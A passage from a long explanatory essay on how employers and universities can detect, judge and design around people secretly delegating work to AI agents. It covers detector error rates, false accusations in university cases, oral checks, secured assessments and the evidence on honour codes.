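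According to PPC Land, a trade publication, the narrow scope of the measurements was decisive. The ten-minute signal applied only to certain warehouse tasks, and the third signal covered only the moments around scheduled breaks. A scanner also records fairly directly whether someone is handling goods, while an idle mouse is poor evidence of whether an analyst is thinking. For an office, that difference probably matters as much as the number of minutes.

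The Amazon ruling on storage could make slow investigations harder. Verizon's investigators were able to look back through six months of connections. Security logs serve a different purpose from productivity scores and may justify longer storage, but after the ruling an employer would struggle to defend keeping every worker's keystrokes for six months in case someone had used an agent.

Employee monitoring was one of the three main subjects of the 83 sanctions that the regulator CNIL imposed in 2025, along with cookies and data security (*Sanctions and corrective measures*, 2026).

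### The United States

American employers have more freedom. The federal Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 forbids intercepting electronic messages, with exceptions for consent and some business uses. Many firms obtain consent through a computer policy that staff accept when they join. Some states also require employers to notify staff of monitoring. Connecticut and Delaware have long had such laws, and since May 2022 New York has required private employers to tell new staff in writing if they monitor email, phone or internet use.

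Under these rules, an American firm that has given notice can generally record which AI services its laptops connect to, take screenshots, and read conversations in accounts it pays for. But the 1986 act also bans unauthorised access to messages stored with an online provider. An employer that used a password saved on the analyst's work laptop to open the analyst's private chatbot account would risk breaking that ban, even though it owned the laptop.

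### Watching people sit exams

Many universities already use proctoring software to monitor students closely during exams they take at home. The software records the student through a webcam, often records the screen too, and flags suspicious-looking behaviour for a person to review.

Laura Bergmans and colleagues at the University of Twente in the Netherlands tested one such product, Proctorio, in 2021 on 30 computer-science students taking an exam. They asked six students to cheat and five others to act nervous but answer honestly. Proctorio flagged none of the six cheaters, and a human reviewer caught one. With so few cheaters, Proctorio could have missed all six by chance even if it normally detects up to about 40%, and computer-science students are probably better than most at evading software. Most of the students still believed that proctoring would deter cheating, and Bergmans and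 colleagues compared it to a placebo.

Proctoring also has legal limits, at least at public universities. In 2022 a federal judge in Ohio ruled that Cleveland State University had carried out an unreasonable search when it made a student show his bedroom on camera before a chemistry test. The constitutional rule behind that decision applies to public bodies, not private employers.

This kind of software is less suited to workplaces than to exams. An exam lasts a few hours and usually bans outside help, so a second screen or a whispered question is suspicious in itself. An analyst works 40 hours a week, may use most tools openly, and talks to colleagues all day. An agent also needs no visible attention while it works. In the Verizon case, a webcam would have shown the developer at his desk looking at his monitor, just as his employer found him.

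## How much evidence is enough to accuse someone?

A reader's hunch, a detector's score and an unexpected log-in can all be misleading. A manager who has one of these as evidence against the analyst has to decide whether to ask about it, open an inquiry or leave it alone. That decision depends first on how likely the suspicion is to be right.

### What one flag is worth

After a training workshop, the markers in *Can training improve marker accuracy at detecting contract cheating?* flagged 82% of the bought assignments and 13% of the genuine ones. Suppose a firm used an equally accurate test to check whether AI agents had written any of 1,000 reports.

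| | Agents wrote 30% | Agents wrote 5% | Agents wrote 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' reports | 300 | 50 | 20 |
| Correct flags | 246 | 41 | 16 |
| Analysts' own reports | 700 | 950 | 980 |
| False flags | 91 | 124 | 127 |
| Share of flags that are right | 73% | 25% | 11% |

At 5%, the 950 honest reports produce about three false flags for every correct one. The general formula is:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

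For the 5% column this gives (0.82 × 0.05) ÷ (0.82 × 0.05 + 0.13 × 0.95), or about 25%.

The *likelihood ratio* measures the strength of a flag separately from the base rate. It is sensitivity divided by one minus specificity, here 0.82 ÷ 0.13, or 6.3, so an agent's report is 6.3 times as likely to be flagged as an honest one. Multiplying the odds before the flag by this ratio gives the odds after it. A 5% base rate means odds of 1 to 19, which become 6.3 to 19 after a flag, again a 25% probability.

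Even a much better test can mislead. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) gives the example of a detector that flags 95% of AI essays and 5% of human ones, a likelihood ratio of 19. If AI wrote 1% of the essays, only 16% of the essays it flagged would be AI-written.

The ratio also depends on which results the accuser counts as a flag. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram on essays from before ChatGPT, and both rarely labeled a human essay "AI". Counting "mixed" labels too raised false alarms considerably, and for GPTZero they rose about tenfold when less confident results also counted. A manager who counts "mixed" as a flag therefore can't cite the error rate for "AI" alone.

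### Why a second flag may add little

If a second test is as good as the first, makes unrelated mistakes, and also flags the report, the manager can multiply the odds by 6.3 again. They become about 40 to 19, a 68% chance that an agent wrote the report. In the group of 1,000, both tests would flag 34 of the 50 reports written by agents and 16 of the 950 honest ones.

Two programs that check the same text rarely make independent errors. *Style as a Confound* (2026) tested several detectors on academic texts from 2018 to 2022 and found false-alarm rates from under 1% to nearly 100%. Detectors that judge how predictable the words are had the highest rates. Two detectors of this kind would flag the same second-language writer for the same reason. Suppose the second program flags 90% of the agents' reports that the first one caught, but also 60% of the honest reports that the first one wrongly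 flagged. The second flag then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5 and raises the probability that an agent wrote the report from 25% to 33%.

Repeated flags from one program are also weak evidence, because the program may be making the same mistake each time. *AI and academic misconduct*, from the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), the ombudsman for student complaints in England and Wales, describes a case in which a panel gave a student zero for an essay after a detector flagged it. The same software had flagged an earlier essay, and the university had accepted then that the student had not used AI. The student argued that the software was biased against their writing style, and the OIA upheld the complaint. A manager might see two such flags on an employee's reports as a pattern of cheating.

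Computer records are more independent of writing style, but the same innocent cause can affect both. If the analyst from Madrid drafts in Spanish and pastes in a chatbot's translation, the detector may flag the wording and the file history will show one large paste, even though the analysis is the analyst's own.

### When a correct flag says nothing about secrecy

Suppose agents wrote 450 of the 1,000 reports, 400 with the manager's knowledge and 50 secretly. A perfect detector would flag exactly those 450, but only 11% of them would be cases of secret delegation. If every analyst used an agent, the detector would flag everyone and the likelihood ratio would be 1, so a flag would not help identify who had concealed it.

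*Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection* (2026) argues that the weight of evidence depends on the rules that apply. Strong evidence that a model drafted a text is decisive in a closed-book exam, means little in a marketing document, and is expected in a coding project with approved agents. The paper recommends replacing "AI detected" with an estimated probability that someone broke the rule, such as 0.38, along with the weaknesses of the estimate. "Insufficient evidence" should also be an option, because where violations are rare, most guesses that someone broke the rule are wrong.

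A flag can even be evidence that a worker did not secretly delegate. Programs known as humanizers rewrite AI text to escape detection, and Karr and colleagues found that detectors caught fewer than 4% of AI rewrites that had been through one. Pangram had flagged at least 64% of the abstracts that AI had only edited. In a firm where honest analysts polish their English with a chatbot and secret delegators all use a humanizer, the likelihood ratio would be below 4 ÷ 64, or about 0.06, and most flags would fall on the honest analysts.

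An accuser therefore has to establish four facts:

1. A rule or clear instruction required the worker to do the work personally or to disclose an agent.
2. The worker knew this, or had a fair chance to know it.
3. An agent did a substantial part of the work.
4. The employer or client had a false impression of who did it because of what the worker said or left out.

A detector provides evidence about only the third fact, and that evidence is not very direct. Being fairly sure of each fact is not enough to be sure of all four. If each is 80% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all four hold is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%.

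A student's own words can supply most of the evidence. In one OIA case, a student told examiners that AI had helped to write their dissertation, but had declared no AI use on a submission form that asked about it. No one needed a detector, and the OIA found the student's complaint unjustified.

### What universities have to prove

Australian universities decide cases on the *balance of probabilities*, which means they must find that misconduct is more likely than not. Awdry (2026), in *Role-specific guide to promoting academic integrity, and managing and investigating academic misconduct*, adds that a more serious outcome needs stronger evidence. But the Dutch Council of State, the country's highest court for education disputes, requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Erasmus Magazine's *AI in thesis is not always fraud, rules highest education court* describes how the court applied this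 standard in three cases in 2026.

In Dutch court cases about students' use of AI, the standard of proof depends heavily in practice on whether an innocent explanation holds up when checked. A marketing student in Groningen had submitted a thesis with invented entries in the bibliography, and explained that ChatGPT had garbled the list while reorganising it. The examiners suspected that three references in the main text were also invented. The judge searched online, found suitable sources for all three, and cleared the student of fraud. A student in Rotterdam lost her case. Her programme allowed AI only if students declared their prompts and what they had used from the answers, and she had submitted one incomplete declaration for two assignments. In Maastricht, a student denied using AI and blamed her errors on working hurriedly from memory and incomplete notes, but the notes she handed in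 did not contain the errors. The judge had no conclusive proof but still thought fraud was the best explanation.

The threshold for acting can be worked out from the costs of being wrong. If the probability of misconduct is *p*, acting risks a wrongful accusation with probability 1 − *p*, and doing nothing risks a missed case with probability *p*. Acting is better when:

*p* > cost of a wrongful accusation ÷ (cost of a wrongful accusation + cost of a missed case)

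If dismissing an honest analyst is as bad as missing a dishonest one, the threshold for dismissal is 50%, the balance of probabilities. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 90%. With a base rate of 5%, reaching 90% takes a combined likelihood ratio of 171. Two independent flags, each as good as the markers', give only 40, and three give about 250. A friendly question does an honest analyst much less harm. If that harm is a third as bad as missing a dishonest analyst, the threshold for asking is 25%, so a single flag may be enough to ask but is far from enough to dismiss.

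Guidance for universities takes the same approach. Awdry advises that an AI detector's result should never be the only evidence against a student. *Substantiating contract cheating* (2026), from Australia's higher education regulator, TEQSA, treats odd features of an essay as a reason to check other sources, such as log-ins, file data and earlier assignments. It warns that a single anomaly often has a legitimate explanation. For example, a student whose account connects from two places may be travelling or sharing a computer with a housemate. Phillip Dawson, who worked on the marker studies, told Times Higher Education in 2019 that people should make the decision "with input from the systems".

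Investigators usually talk to the student next. TEQSA recommends an informal conversation, an approach developed at the University of New South Wales, in which investigators use plain language and rule out the most serious penalty for students who honestly admit misconduct. An admission is good evidence, but the offer also gives an innocent student who fears expulsion a reason to confess. Awdry writes that reasonable grounds plus a student's inability to answer questions about the work are enough for a finding.

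### False accusations

In 2024 Orion Newby, an autistic first-year student at Adelphi University in New York State, received a zero for a history essay that Turnitin's detector had scored as 100% AI. His parents ran the essay through two other detectors, which put the chance of AI at 0%. The university kept the finding and ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop. In January 2026 the New York Supreme Court, Nassau County, in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (2026), annulled the finding and told the university to clear his record. Judge Marber gave several reasons:

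- The professor who had accused Newby later encouraged him to contest the finding, which undermined the accusation.
- The university did not consider the results of the other two detectors.
- It did not let him bring an adviser of his choice.
- The official who issued the decision also handled the appeal.

Newby won because the university could not justify its conclusion. The court did not decide who had written the essay, and Newby would have been entitled to the same procedure if he had used AI.

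The same mistakes recur elsewhere. *Catching the wrong students* (Aformeziem, 2026) describes a student in England who speaks English as a second language and told a panel that this was why they had used Google to find synonyms. The panel wrote the answer down as a confession to AI paraphrasing. The OIA partly upheld the student's complaint, noting among other things that the university had never considered whether Turnitin's detector might be less reliable for non-native speakers. In Times Higher Education's *It is too easy to falsely accuse a student of using AI*, a lawyer describes a department that found a student guilty by default unless she contested the charge. In Russia, the Supreme Court of Tatarstan ruled that a Moscow university had unlawfully expelled a student over a program's finding that AI wrote her thesis. The court stressed that the program's report was only probabilistic,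 according to Учительская газета's *Студентка московского вуза, отчисленная из-за ИИ, доказала свою невиновность* (2026).

The successful appeals that make the news can't show how often accusations are wrong, and universities sometimes win. Ali (2026), in *AI controversy costs Dubai student his place in master’s programme*, reports that a Dubai court upheld a master's student's dismissal in a case that also involved fabricated references. Both sides can check whether a reference exists. Bassett, Bradshaw and colleagues (2026), in *Heads we win, tails you lose*, object to detectors because nobody can verify a detector's estimates in this way.

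### An inquiry into the analyst's report

University procedures don't bind employers, but most of the steps transfer. Suppose the analyst's July report reads unlike the earlier ones and a detector labels it "AI". The manager could proceed as follows:

1. Write down which rule the analyst may have broken and when the firm told staff about it. If there was no such rule, the manager can ask for disclosure from August onwards, but has little basis for an accusation about July.
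2. Look for evidence that doesn't depend on wording. Microsoft Word, for example, gives each editing session its own code, and TEQSA notes that investigators use these codes to spot large pasted passages. One university pressed accused students for their search histories, Dataconomy reports, but the firm should stick to its own files and systems.
3. Ask early and openly, with a question such as "How did you put the July report together?" In one of the OIA's cases, a student said that a long delay before the oral examination had affected their memory of the work, and the OIA found the complaint justified. An analyst who has written two more reports since July will also have forgotten some of the reasoning.
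4. If the answers don't resolve the matter, put the allegation in writing, with the rule, the suspicious passages and all the evidence, including the detector's name and score. The analyst needs time to reply, a companion at any meeting, and the chance to produce notes and drafts. The OIA's *Casework note* puts the burden of proof on the accuser, so the analyst doesn't have to prove that no agent was involved.
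5. Check the analyst's explanation. In Open Universiteit's *CBE2025-195* (2026), a Dutch student said that wrong sources had been left over from cuts to his thesis. His examiners looked at earlier versions and reported that a source he explained this way was not in them.
6. Have someone other than the manager decide on each of the four facts and give written reasons, and a third person hear any appeal. Awdry advises decision-makers not to learn of earlier misconduct until they have reached a finding, because it would bias them.

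A small company without three suitable people can ask an outsider to hear the appeal. If a client suspects a freelancer, the client may have to rely on the conversation and any drafts the freelancer can show.

Step 2 needs particular care when the work follows a template. In another OIA case, an MBA student used a detector to argue that AI had partly written their dissertation feedback. The university replied that its markers had worked from a set template and had not used AI, and the OIA found the complaint unjustified. The analyst's monthly report also follows a template, so it could raise the same false suspicion.

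If the firm wrongly dismisses the analyst, the analyst loses a salary and perhaps a reputation, and the firm loses a good employee and may have to defend itself in court. Colleagues may also stop using chatbots to help with their English, even though the firm allows it. If the firm misses a real case, it keeps relying on figures that perhaps nobody has checked properly. Real cases are easy to miss. Dawson told Times Higher Education that academics often drop accusations as "too hard and too time-consuming".

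A manager who suspects AI use but says nothing can also do harm. The University of Sydney's *False flags and broken trust* cites research in which markers suspected AI use and gave some genuine student work lower marks for being "too perfect". If a manager quietly marks down an analyst's performance review for the same reason, the analyst never gets a chance to reply.

The analyst writes a report every month, so the firm doesn't have to decide the matter on July's report alone. If the evidence is inconclusive, the manager can close the inquiry, state the disclosure rule clearly and ask to see the working files for August. Waiting a month does the firm little harm unless the agent is leaking confidential data or the figures feed into an urgent decision, while a wrongful dismissal is hard to undo.

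## Can work be redesigned so that secret delegation fails or stops mattering?

A firm that can't determine who wrote an analyst's report can still change how it assigns the next one. Universities have redesigned assignments for years, first to make it harder for students to buy completed work and more recently to make it harder for them to delegate the work to a language model.

### Which assignments students outsource

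Bretag, Harper and colleagues (2019), in *Contract cheating and assessment design*, surveyed 14,086 students and 1,147 teaching staff at eight universities. They asked the students how likely contract cheating was in different kinds of task. A summary of the study, *Educators need more resources to tackle contract cheating in universities*, gives these results:

| Kind of task | Students who thought cheating likely |
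|---|---|
| Counts for a large part of the grade, or has a short deadline | About a third |
| Requires research, analysis and thinking | 19% |
| Has no right or wrong answer | 15% |
| Brings together important knowledge and skills | 14% |
| Develops skills for a profession | 10% |

Some lecturers set short deadlines to prevent cheating, but students thought those tasks were among the most likely to be bought. They thought cheating was least likely in oral explanations of written work, tasks done in class, tasks unique to each student, and reflections on a work placement. Only a quarter to a third of lecturers set such tasks even moderately often, according to Times Higher Education's *Lecturers struggling to combat essay mills with assessment design*.

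These are students' opinions, not counts of cheating, and they predate ChatGPT. An agent can read a student's notes and finish the work in minutes, so giving each student a unique task probably offers less protection than it did in 2019, though a task done in the room still offers protection.

*Does authentic assessment assure academic integrity?* (Ellis, van Haeringen and colleagues, 2019) examined 221 orders on essay-writing websites and 198 assignments in which contract cheating had been found. It rated each task on five features of "authenticity", or resemblance to work outside the university, such as its complexity and its effect on the real world. Students routinely bought tasks with none, some or all of these features, although many lecturers had believed that authentic tasks were hard to outsource. The study can't show whether students buy authentic tasks less often, because we don't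 know how many they did themselves. But the finding is discouraging for employers, because nearly all paid work is already authentic.

*Detecting contract cheating (2020)* concludes that exams are not inherently secure and that staff need to get better at noticing cheating in them.

### Changing the rules or changing the task

A firm might tell its analysts that AI may correct the wording of a report but not do the analysis. Corbin, Dawson and Liu (2025), in *Talk is cheap*, call this kind of change *discursive* because it consists only of instructions that people can ignore. A *structural* change alters the task itself. For example, a requirement that analysts present their findings in a meeting and take questions applies whether or not they have read the rule about AI.

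Corbin and colleagues are especially critical of the "traffic light" schemes that many universities use to show how much AI a task allows. Police and cameras enforce real traffic lights, but a student working at home can safely ignore a red label. The researchers call the result an "enforcement illusion".

Carrigan (2026), in *We need structural changes to assessment rather than discursive changes*, accepts much of this but thinks it overstated. Carrigan argues that clear rules help most students, who probably want to follow them, and let a university handle misconduct more precisely. Structural changes often require lecturers to follow how each student works. Carrigan, who ran a large postgraduate programme, doubts they can do this unless classes are small and the teacher knows the students. In large classes they have to do it through digital platforms, which brings back the security problem.

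A manager with six analysts has the small group that Carrigan describes, but a platform with thousands of freelancers does not, and neither does a client who buys one file from a stranger.

### Secured and open tasks at Sydney

Liu's university, Sydney, has built its whole system around this distinction. Students there handed in over 2.2 million pieces of assessed work in 2024, far more than anyone could supervise. The University of Sydney's *The Sydney Assessment Framework* therefore divides all assessment into two kinds:

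- *Open* tasks help students learn. Students may use any AI they like, and teachers may not ban or restrict it.
- *Secured* tasks establish what a student can do. They take place in person under supervision, and staff can keep out devices such as smart glasses and earpieces. The examiner decides whether to allow AI.

One piece of work can include both open and secured tasks. A student might prepare a presentation with AI and then answer questions about it in person.

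Supervision is costly and intrusive, so the University of Sydney uses it sparingly. Its *Education in the age of AI* (August 2026) proposes concentrating secured tasks at graduation and at a few points where students move on to harder material. It calls integrity "a design challenge" rather than mainly a matter of enforcing rules. By 2027, all of Sydney's online programmes will probably need some in-person assessment. From January 2027, the University of New South Wales will require secured assessment of what its degrees are meant to teach.

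Corbin and colleagues warn that the enforcement illusion persists unless lecturers redesign the open tasks too, instead of just calling them open. The Mind File's *The off-ramp* objects that only the secured tasks will count when a university has to defend a degree, which will undo progress in including students who do badly in supervised tests.

An employer could borrow the idea of securing a few assessments and leaving other work open. For an analyst, the secured assessments might come at hiring, at the end of probation, and before promotion to a job that depends on unaided judgement. The monthly reports in between would be open work. The firm would learn only what the analyst can do, so this approach suits a firm that worries about competence better than one that wants to know who wrote a particular report.

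### The oral check

An *oral check* is a conversation in which people explain and defend work they have submitted as their own. The International Center for Academic Integrity advises examiners to look for a consistent understanding of the concepts and familiarity with the work's sources, methods and limitations. A mismatch with the written work matters only if it is large and systematic, because some people write better than they speak.

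The analyst's manager might ask:

1. Why did you compare July with June and not with last July?
2. Which figure are you least sure of?
3. What did you look at and leave out?
4. If the northern warehouse reopened in October, which of your conclusions would change?

The last question is the hardest to prepare for because the report doesn't contain the answer. An analyst who worked through the figures can probably reason it out, but one who only skimmed the agent's draft will struggle.

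Oral checks test understanding, which is related to authorship but not the same. An analyst who delegated everything to an agent and then studied the result carefully may do well, while a nervous analyst who wrote every word may do badly. According to *Leveraging Oral Assessments to Enhance Learning and Integrity in Teaching Data Analytics (2024)*, oral checks can't completely prevent cheating but let examiners probe understanding more deeply. They work best against people who have barely read the work they submit.

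Cost has been the main obstacle to oral exams. At New York University, Panos Ipeirotis and Konstantinos Rizakos taught a course on AI products in which written assignments began to look "suspiciously good", according to The Decoder's *NYU professor fights AI cheating with AI-powered oral exams*. They started questioning students in class without warning, then had an AI voice agent give the final exam. The agent asked about each student's group project, followed up on the answers, and gave hints when a student got stuck. *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (Ipeirotis and Rizakos, 2026) reports that 36 exams cost $15, or $0.42 each. At the $25 an hour mentioned by Washington Square News (2026), a teaching assistant would cost about $8 for a 20-minute conversation.

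Washington Square News also reports that about 70% of the students said the exam tested their understanding better, but only 13% preferred it to a written exam and 83% found it more stressful. The agent sometimes asked several questions at once, which is hard to follow by ear. According to NYU Stern, the current system asks one question at a time, sets each student's topics beforehand and records the session. Setting the topics beforehand makes the exams easier to compare, and the recording lets someone review a disputed grade.

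Ipeirotis and Rizakos write that students can't outsource an oral exam to a language model, but this is doubtful when students log in from home, as Fortune (2026) describes. A second AI could listen to the questions and put answers on the screen. A manager's video call to question a remote analyst has the same weakness. Sydney counts a task as secured only if it happens in person.

Oral checks put people at a disadvantage if they speak hesitantly, are working in a second language, or have a disability that affects conversation. Sending the questions in advance would help them, but it would also give an agent time to write the answers. A safer option would be to hold the check in person and allow notes, long pauses, written answers or another language.

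### Software that quizzes writers

Another way to save time is to have software ask the questions. Quesnel and Stoesz (2025), in *How well do students know their writing?*, tested a program called Auth+ with 24 computer-science students at the University of Manitoba. The students uploaded an eight-page paper, and the program gave them a timed quiz of about three minutes with three kinds of question:

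- *Content:* pick out your own sentences from among other students' sentences.
- *Style:* tell your original sentences from altered versions.
- *Memory:* fill in the missing word in one of your sentences.

Anyone who scored below 75% failed and needed investigation. Nine of the 23 students with scores failed, even though the volunteers knew the study was about cheating and had little reason to take part if they had bought their papers.

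Chance could account for that many failures. The scores show that the quiz had six questions, so a student could miss only one and still pass. On average, students got 78% right. If each student had a 78% chance of answering each question correctly, about 39% would fail by chance, the same share that actually failed.

Students who remembered more details from a short story about a bank robbery also scored higher, so the quiz partly measured memory. The scores were not clearly related to the warning signs of contract cheating that the instructor and graders had looked for, though nobody has properly validated those signs either. Students complained that some questions used quotations from their sources instead of their own words.

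Cheats can also prepare for the quiz. In early results from later laboratory experiments, people who studied outsourced or AI-generated text beforehand scored high enough to pass as its authors. So the program might accuse an analyst who wrote a report by hand three weeks ago and clear one who read an agent's report that morning. Quesnel and Stoesz suggest asking about meaning instead of exact wording, since people remember the gist for longer. That would be fairer to honest writers, but the gist is also the easiest part for a cheat to learn.

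Some 62.5% of the students thought the program would deter people from submitting others' work, about as many as said it made them nervous.

### Redesigning the job

The right redesign for a job depends on why the payer wants the work. Crooked Timber's *The text is not the product* (2026) distinguishes texts that are products in themselves, perhaps including user manuals, from texts that are a means to something else. Management may want the monthly sales report itself, or it may want an analyst who comes to understand the sales figures by writing it.

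| Change to the job | Work it suits | How an agent could still help a worker pass |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining decisions live | Analysis, consulting, legal advice, engineering design | It writes a briefing with likely questions and answers |
| Showing work in progress | Long reports, research, software projects | It produces notes and drafts for each stage |
| Being on call for faults | Software and data systems | It finds and repairs the fault |
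| Paying for results | Translations, product descriptions, code that has to pass tests | It does the work, and the payer may not mind |

*Explaining decisions live* would not stop the analyst from delegating. If preparing for the manager's questions takes four hours on top of the two hours of checking, the analyst still saves 34 of the 40 hours. But after preparing, the analyst understands the report and has probably caught some of its errors, so the firm gets much of what it wanted. The check works only if the manager knows enough to ask good questions, and it doesn't apply to work with no decisions to explain, such as data entry.

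*Showing work in progress* helps when early mistakes are hard to fix later. A manager who sees an analyst's charts in the second week can point out a missing region before anyone writes the text. Drafts are weak evidence of authorship, because an agent can make a rough draft as easily as a finished one, and an honest analyst who writes everything on the last day has none to show. The manager learns more from working with the analyst for an hour than from looking at files, because the manager sees how the analyst deals with something unexpected.

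Software firms often make developers responsible for repairing what they release, sometimes in the middle of the night. A developer who releases an agent's code without reading it may be unable to repair it if the agent can't. This gives developers a reason to understand what they release, whoever wrote it. The arrangement only works for faults that someone notices quickly, such as a crashed website.

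*Paying for results* does the most to make secrecy irrelevant, because there are no hours to misreport, but the client has to be able to judge the work. Suppose a shop orders 50 product descriptions and five contain a false claim. Checking 10 at random gives the shop a 69% chance of finding at least one of the five, and checking 20 raises the chance to 93%. The shop can then make payment depend on passing the check.

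Paying for results is harder with the analyst's report, because the result is a better decision by management, which may show up months later or not at all. If the firm pays per report instead, it will mostly reward finished reports, and the analyst will have even less reason to spend time on the difficult explanation. Paying for results doesn't suit a therapist or a night receptionist either.

Freelancers may still hide their use of an AI agent for fear of a lower price next time, unless the client agrees to keep the price the same for some time.

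### When the employer tests the person

In training, certification and hiring, employers, like universities, want to know what someone can do. In July 2025 a partner at the accounting firm KPMG Australia took compulsory training on AI. According to HRD's *KPMG partner fined over AI exam breach*, the test was open-book, and staff could download the reference manual but not upload it to an AI tool. The partner uploaded it to answer a question, and KPMG's monitoring detected this in August. The Irish Times' *KPMG partner in Australia fined over using AI to pass AI test* (2026) reports that the firm fined the partner A$10,000 and made them retake the test.

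KPMG found 28 cases of AI misuse in internal tests between July and February. The firm runs more than 20,000 such tests a year, so these are a tiny share, but they include only the people its systems caught. Others may have used phones that KPMG doesn't monitor. The firm now also blocks access to AI during tests, which is a structural change in Corbin and colleagues' sense, but the block covers only the firm's own devices.

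Cheating on workplace tests predates chatbots. Ho's *U.S. Audit Regulator Disciplines KPMG Australia for Cheating by its Auditors* reports that the regulator fined the firm $450,000 in 2021 after its auditors cheated on internal tests. Staff taking a compulsory online test at their desks often just want to get it over with. The firm could allow AI in the test if staff only need to know where to find a rule, but it has to supervise them if they need to know the rule without help.

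Professional bodies have started to supervise exams in person again. The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants, the world's largest accounting body, moved most of its exams back to test centres in March 2026, after its chief executive said that cheating had outpaced its safeguards. Kingsley Napley's *Accountancy regulators confront AI cheating in exams* (2026) lists exceptions for medical needs and for places without a centre. Much of the burden falls on honest candidates. PQ Magazine's *Remote exams U-turn* reports complaints that Northern Ireland had one centre, that Devon and Cornwall had none, and that one student faced a 280-mile round trip.

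Employers face the same choice when they hire. An applicant who gets a week to do an exercise at home can give it to an agent, in which case the employer learns little except that the applicant can use one. A two-hour exercise in the office, followed by questions about it, is much harder to fake. If the job involves agents, the employer can allow them during the exercise, as Sydney's examiners may, and watch how the applicant instructs them and which errors the applicant catches.

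### Open delegation

The strongest alternative to all of this checking is to allow delegation and make someone answerable for the result. For the monthly report, it could work like this:

1. The firm tells staff which tasks they may give to an agent and which agents they may use.
2. The analyst tells the manager roughly how much of the report the agent did.
3. The analyst signs the report and answers for its errors as if they had written every word.
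4. The manager questions the analyst about it from time to time.
5. The firm lets the analyst keep a fair part of the saved time, or pays a bonus for it.

Nobody then needs to find out who wrote the report, so detectors, style comparisons and network logs become mostly unnecessary. The agent can run on the firm's own systems, where the data is safer than on a private laptop. Managers can also learn which tasks agents do well, which isn't possible while staff hide their use of them. Without the fifth step, though, analysts would still have a reason to hide the agent.

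Being answerable for work can become a formality when people sign more than they can properly check. If checking takes two hours per report, one analyst can answer for 20 reports in a 40-hour week. If the firm assigns 40, each report gets half the checking time it needs, and the signature is weaker assurance that the report is sound. The firm therefore has to limit how much one person signs.

Some work can't be checked well. An analyst who signs an agent's sales report can check the totals against the sales database, but not the explanation for a fall in sales. If that explanation is plausible but wrong, the analyst may sign it in good faith, and the firm can hold the analyst responsible but won't have avoided the mistake. One remedy is for the analyst to write their own explanation before reading the agent's, then look into any disagreement. This takes longer than checking, but it is needed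 only for the parts of the report that can't be checked well.

Openness within a firm also doesn't inform its clients. If a law firm promises a senior partner's judgement but lets the partner delegate it to an agent, the firm itself misleads the client. It has to tell the client or have the partner do the work. Telling the client won't prevent errors, as Deloitte's flawed report on merging universities in Western Australia showed, but it lets the client decide how closely to check.

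Loss of skill is harder to avoid because it follows from delegation whether or not anyone hides it. According to Fourie, critics think that writers who delegate their prose may never acquire the ability that the finished text seems to demonstrate, while advocates point to measured gains in output and quality. The University of Sydney takes the critics' concern seriously and wants students to practise without AI before they use it.

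A firm could do the same with new analysts, and have experienced ones write one report each quarter by hand. Each of these reports would take 38 extra hours, which adds up to 152 hours a year per analyst, a third of the time the agent saves. Analysts would be tempted to secretly use an agent for those reports, so the firm would have to set aside office time for writing them, with someone present.

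## Do honour codes, disclosure rules and bans work?

Supervised tasks and live questioning take up managers' time, so employers and universities also rely on people's word. The oldest formal version is the *honour code*, under which students promise not to cheat and help enforce that promise. Princeton adopted one in 1893. Students sign a pledge on every exam that they have not violated the code, and anyone who suspects a violation must report it to a student-run committee (Jarrett and Gordin, 2026, *Proctoring of In-Class Examinations*). Until 2026, the faculty also had a rule against supervising exams, because students were supposed to do that themselves.

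### What pledges do

The best-known evidence for honour codes comes from surveys. McCabe and Treviño (1993), in *Academic Dishonesty*, surveyed more than 6,000 students at 31 American colleges and found that those at colleges with codes admitted less cheating. But the strongest predictor of a student's cheating was how much the student thought others cheated.

This comparison can't show that the codes caused the difference. Colleges with codes tend to be small, selective and residential, and they may attract applicants who like the idea of a code. Students who have signed a pledge may also be more reluctant to admit breaking it.

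Experiments avoid the first problem by assigning the pledge at random. In *Deterring Cheating in Online Environments* (2015), Corrigan-Gibbs, Gupta and colleagues measured cheating directly among 632 students taking online exams in India and 2,378 people doing a paid online task. An honour code reduced cheating only slightly, and the difference could have been due to chance. A stern warning that spelled out the consequences roughly halved cheating.

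Reminders seem to work mainly on people who are already fairly honest. *Honesty on the Streets* (Pruckner and Sausgruber, 2013) studied sales of an Austrian newspaper that customers took from the street and were trusted to pay for. An appeal to honesty increased payments but didn't change the behaviour of the dishonest customers. A reminder of the law had no effect.

A pledge at work would probably have a similar effect. It might prompt an analyst who had never thought of mentioning an agent to disclose it, but it would do little to stop someone who has already decided to hide it.

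### The signing-first claim

A famous 2012 paper by Shu, Mazar and colleagues, *Signing at the beginning makes ethics salient*, claimed that people report more honestly when they sign a form before filling it in rather than afterwards. Participants solved puzzles for money and then reported their earnings on a mock tax form. Of those who signed first, 37% overstated their earnings, compared with 79% of those who signed at the end.

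The paper also reported a field experiment on 13,488 policies at a car insurer. Customers had to state their current mileage, and a low figure could save them money. Those who signed first reported driving about 10% more, apparently because they were more honest. Several government agencies changed their forms as a result.

The original researchers later joined an attempt to repeat the finding. *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) reports five variations with 4,559 participants and one close repetition with 1,235. Signing first had no effect in any of them. The paper also reports that the insurer's two groups of customers had recorded very different mileages before anyone signed the new form, which random assignment should have prevented.

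In August 2021 the blog Data Colada, run by three behavioural scientists, used the published insurance data to show that someone had fabricated it. Customers' yearly mileage was spread evenly from zero to 50,000 miles and then stopped abruptly, whereas real drivers cluster around a typical distance. The journal retracted the paper in September. Dan Ariely, the author who had obtained the data from the insurer, denied fabricating it. In 2023 the same bloggers reported signs of tampering in the tax-form experiment too.

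An employer therefore has no good reason to expect that moving the analyst's signature to the first page will make the analyst more honest. The signature may still matter legally, wherever it appears.

### Princeton and Stanford after AI

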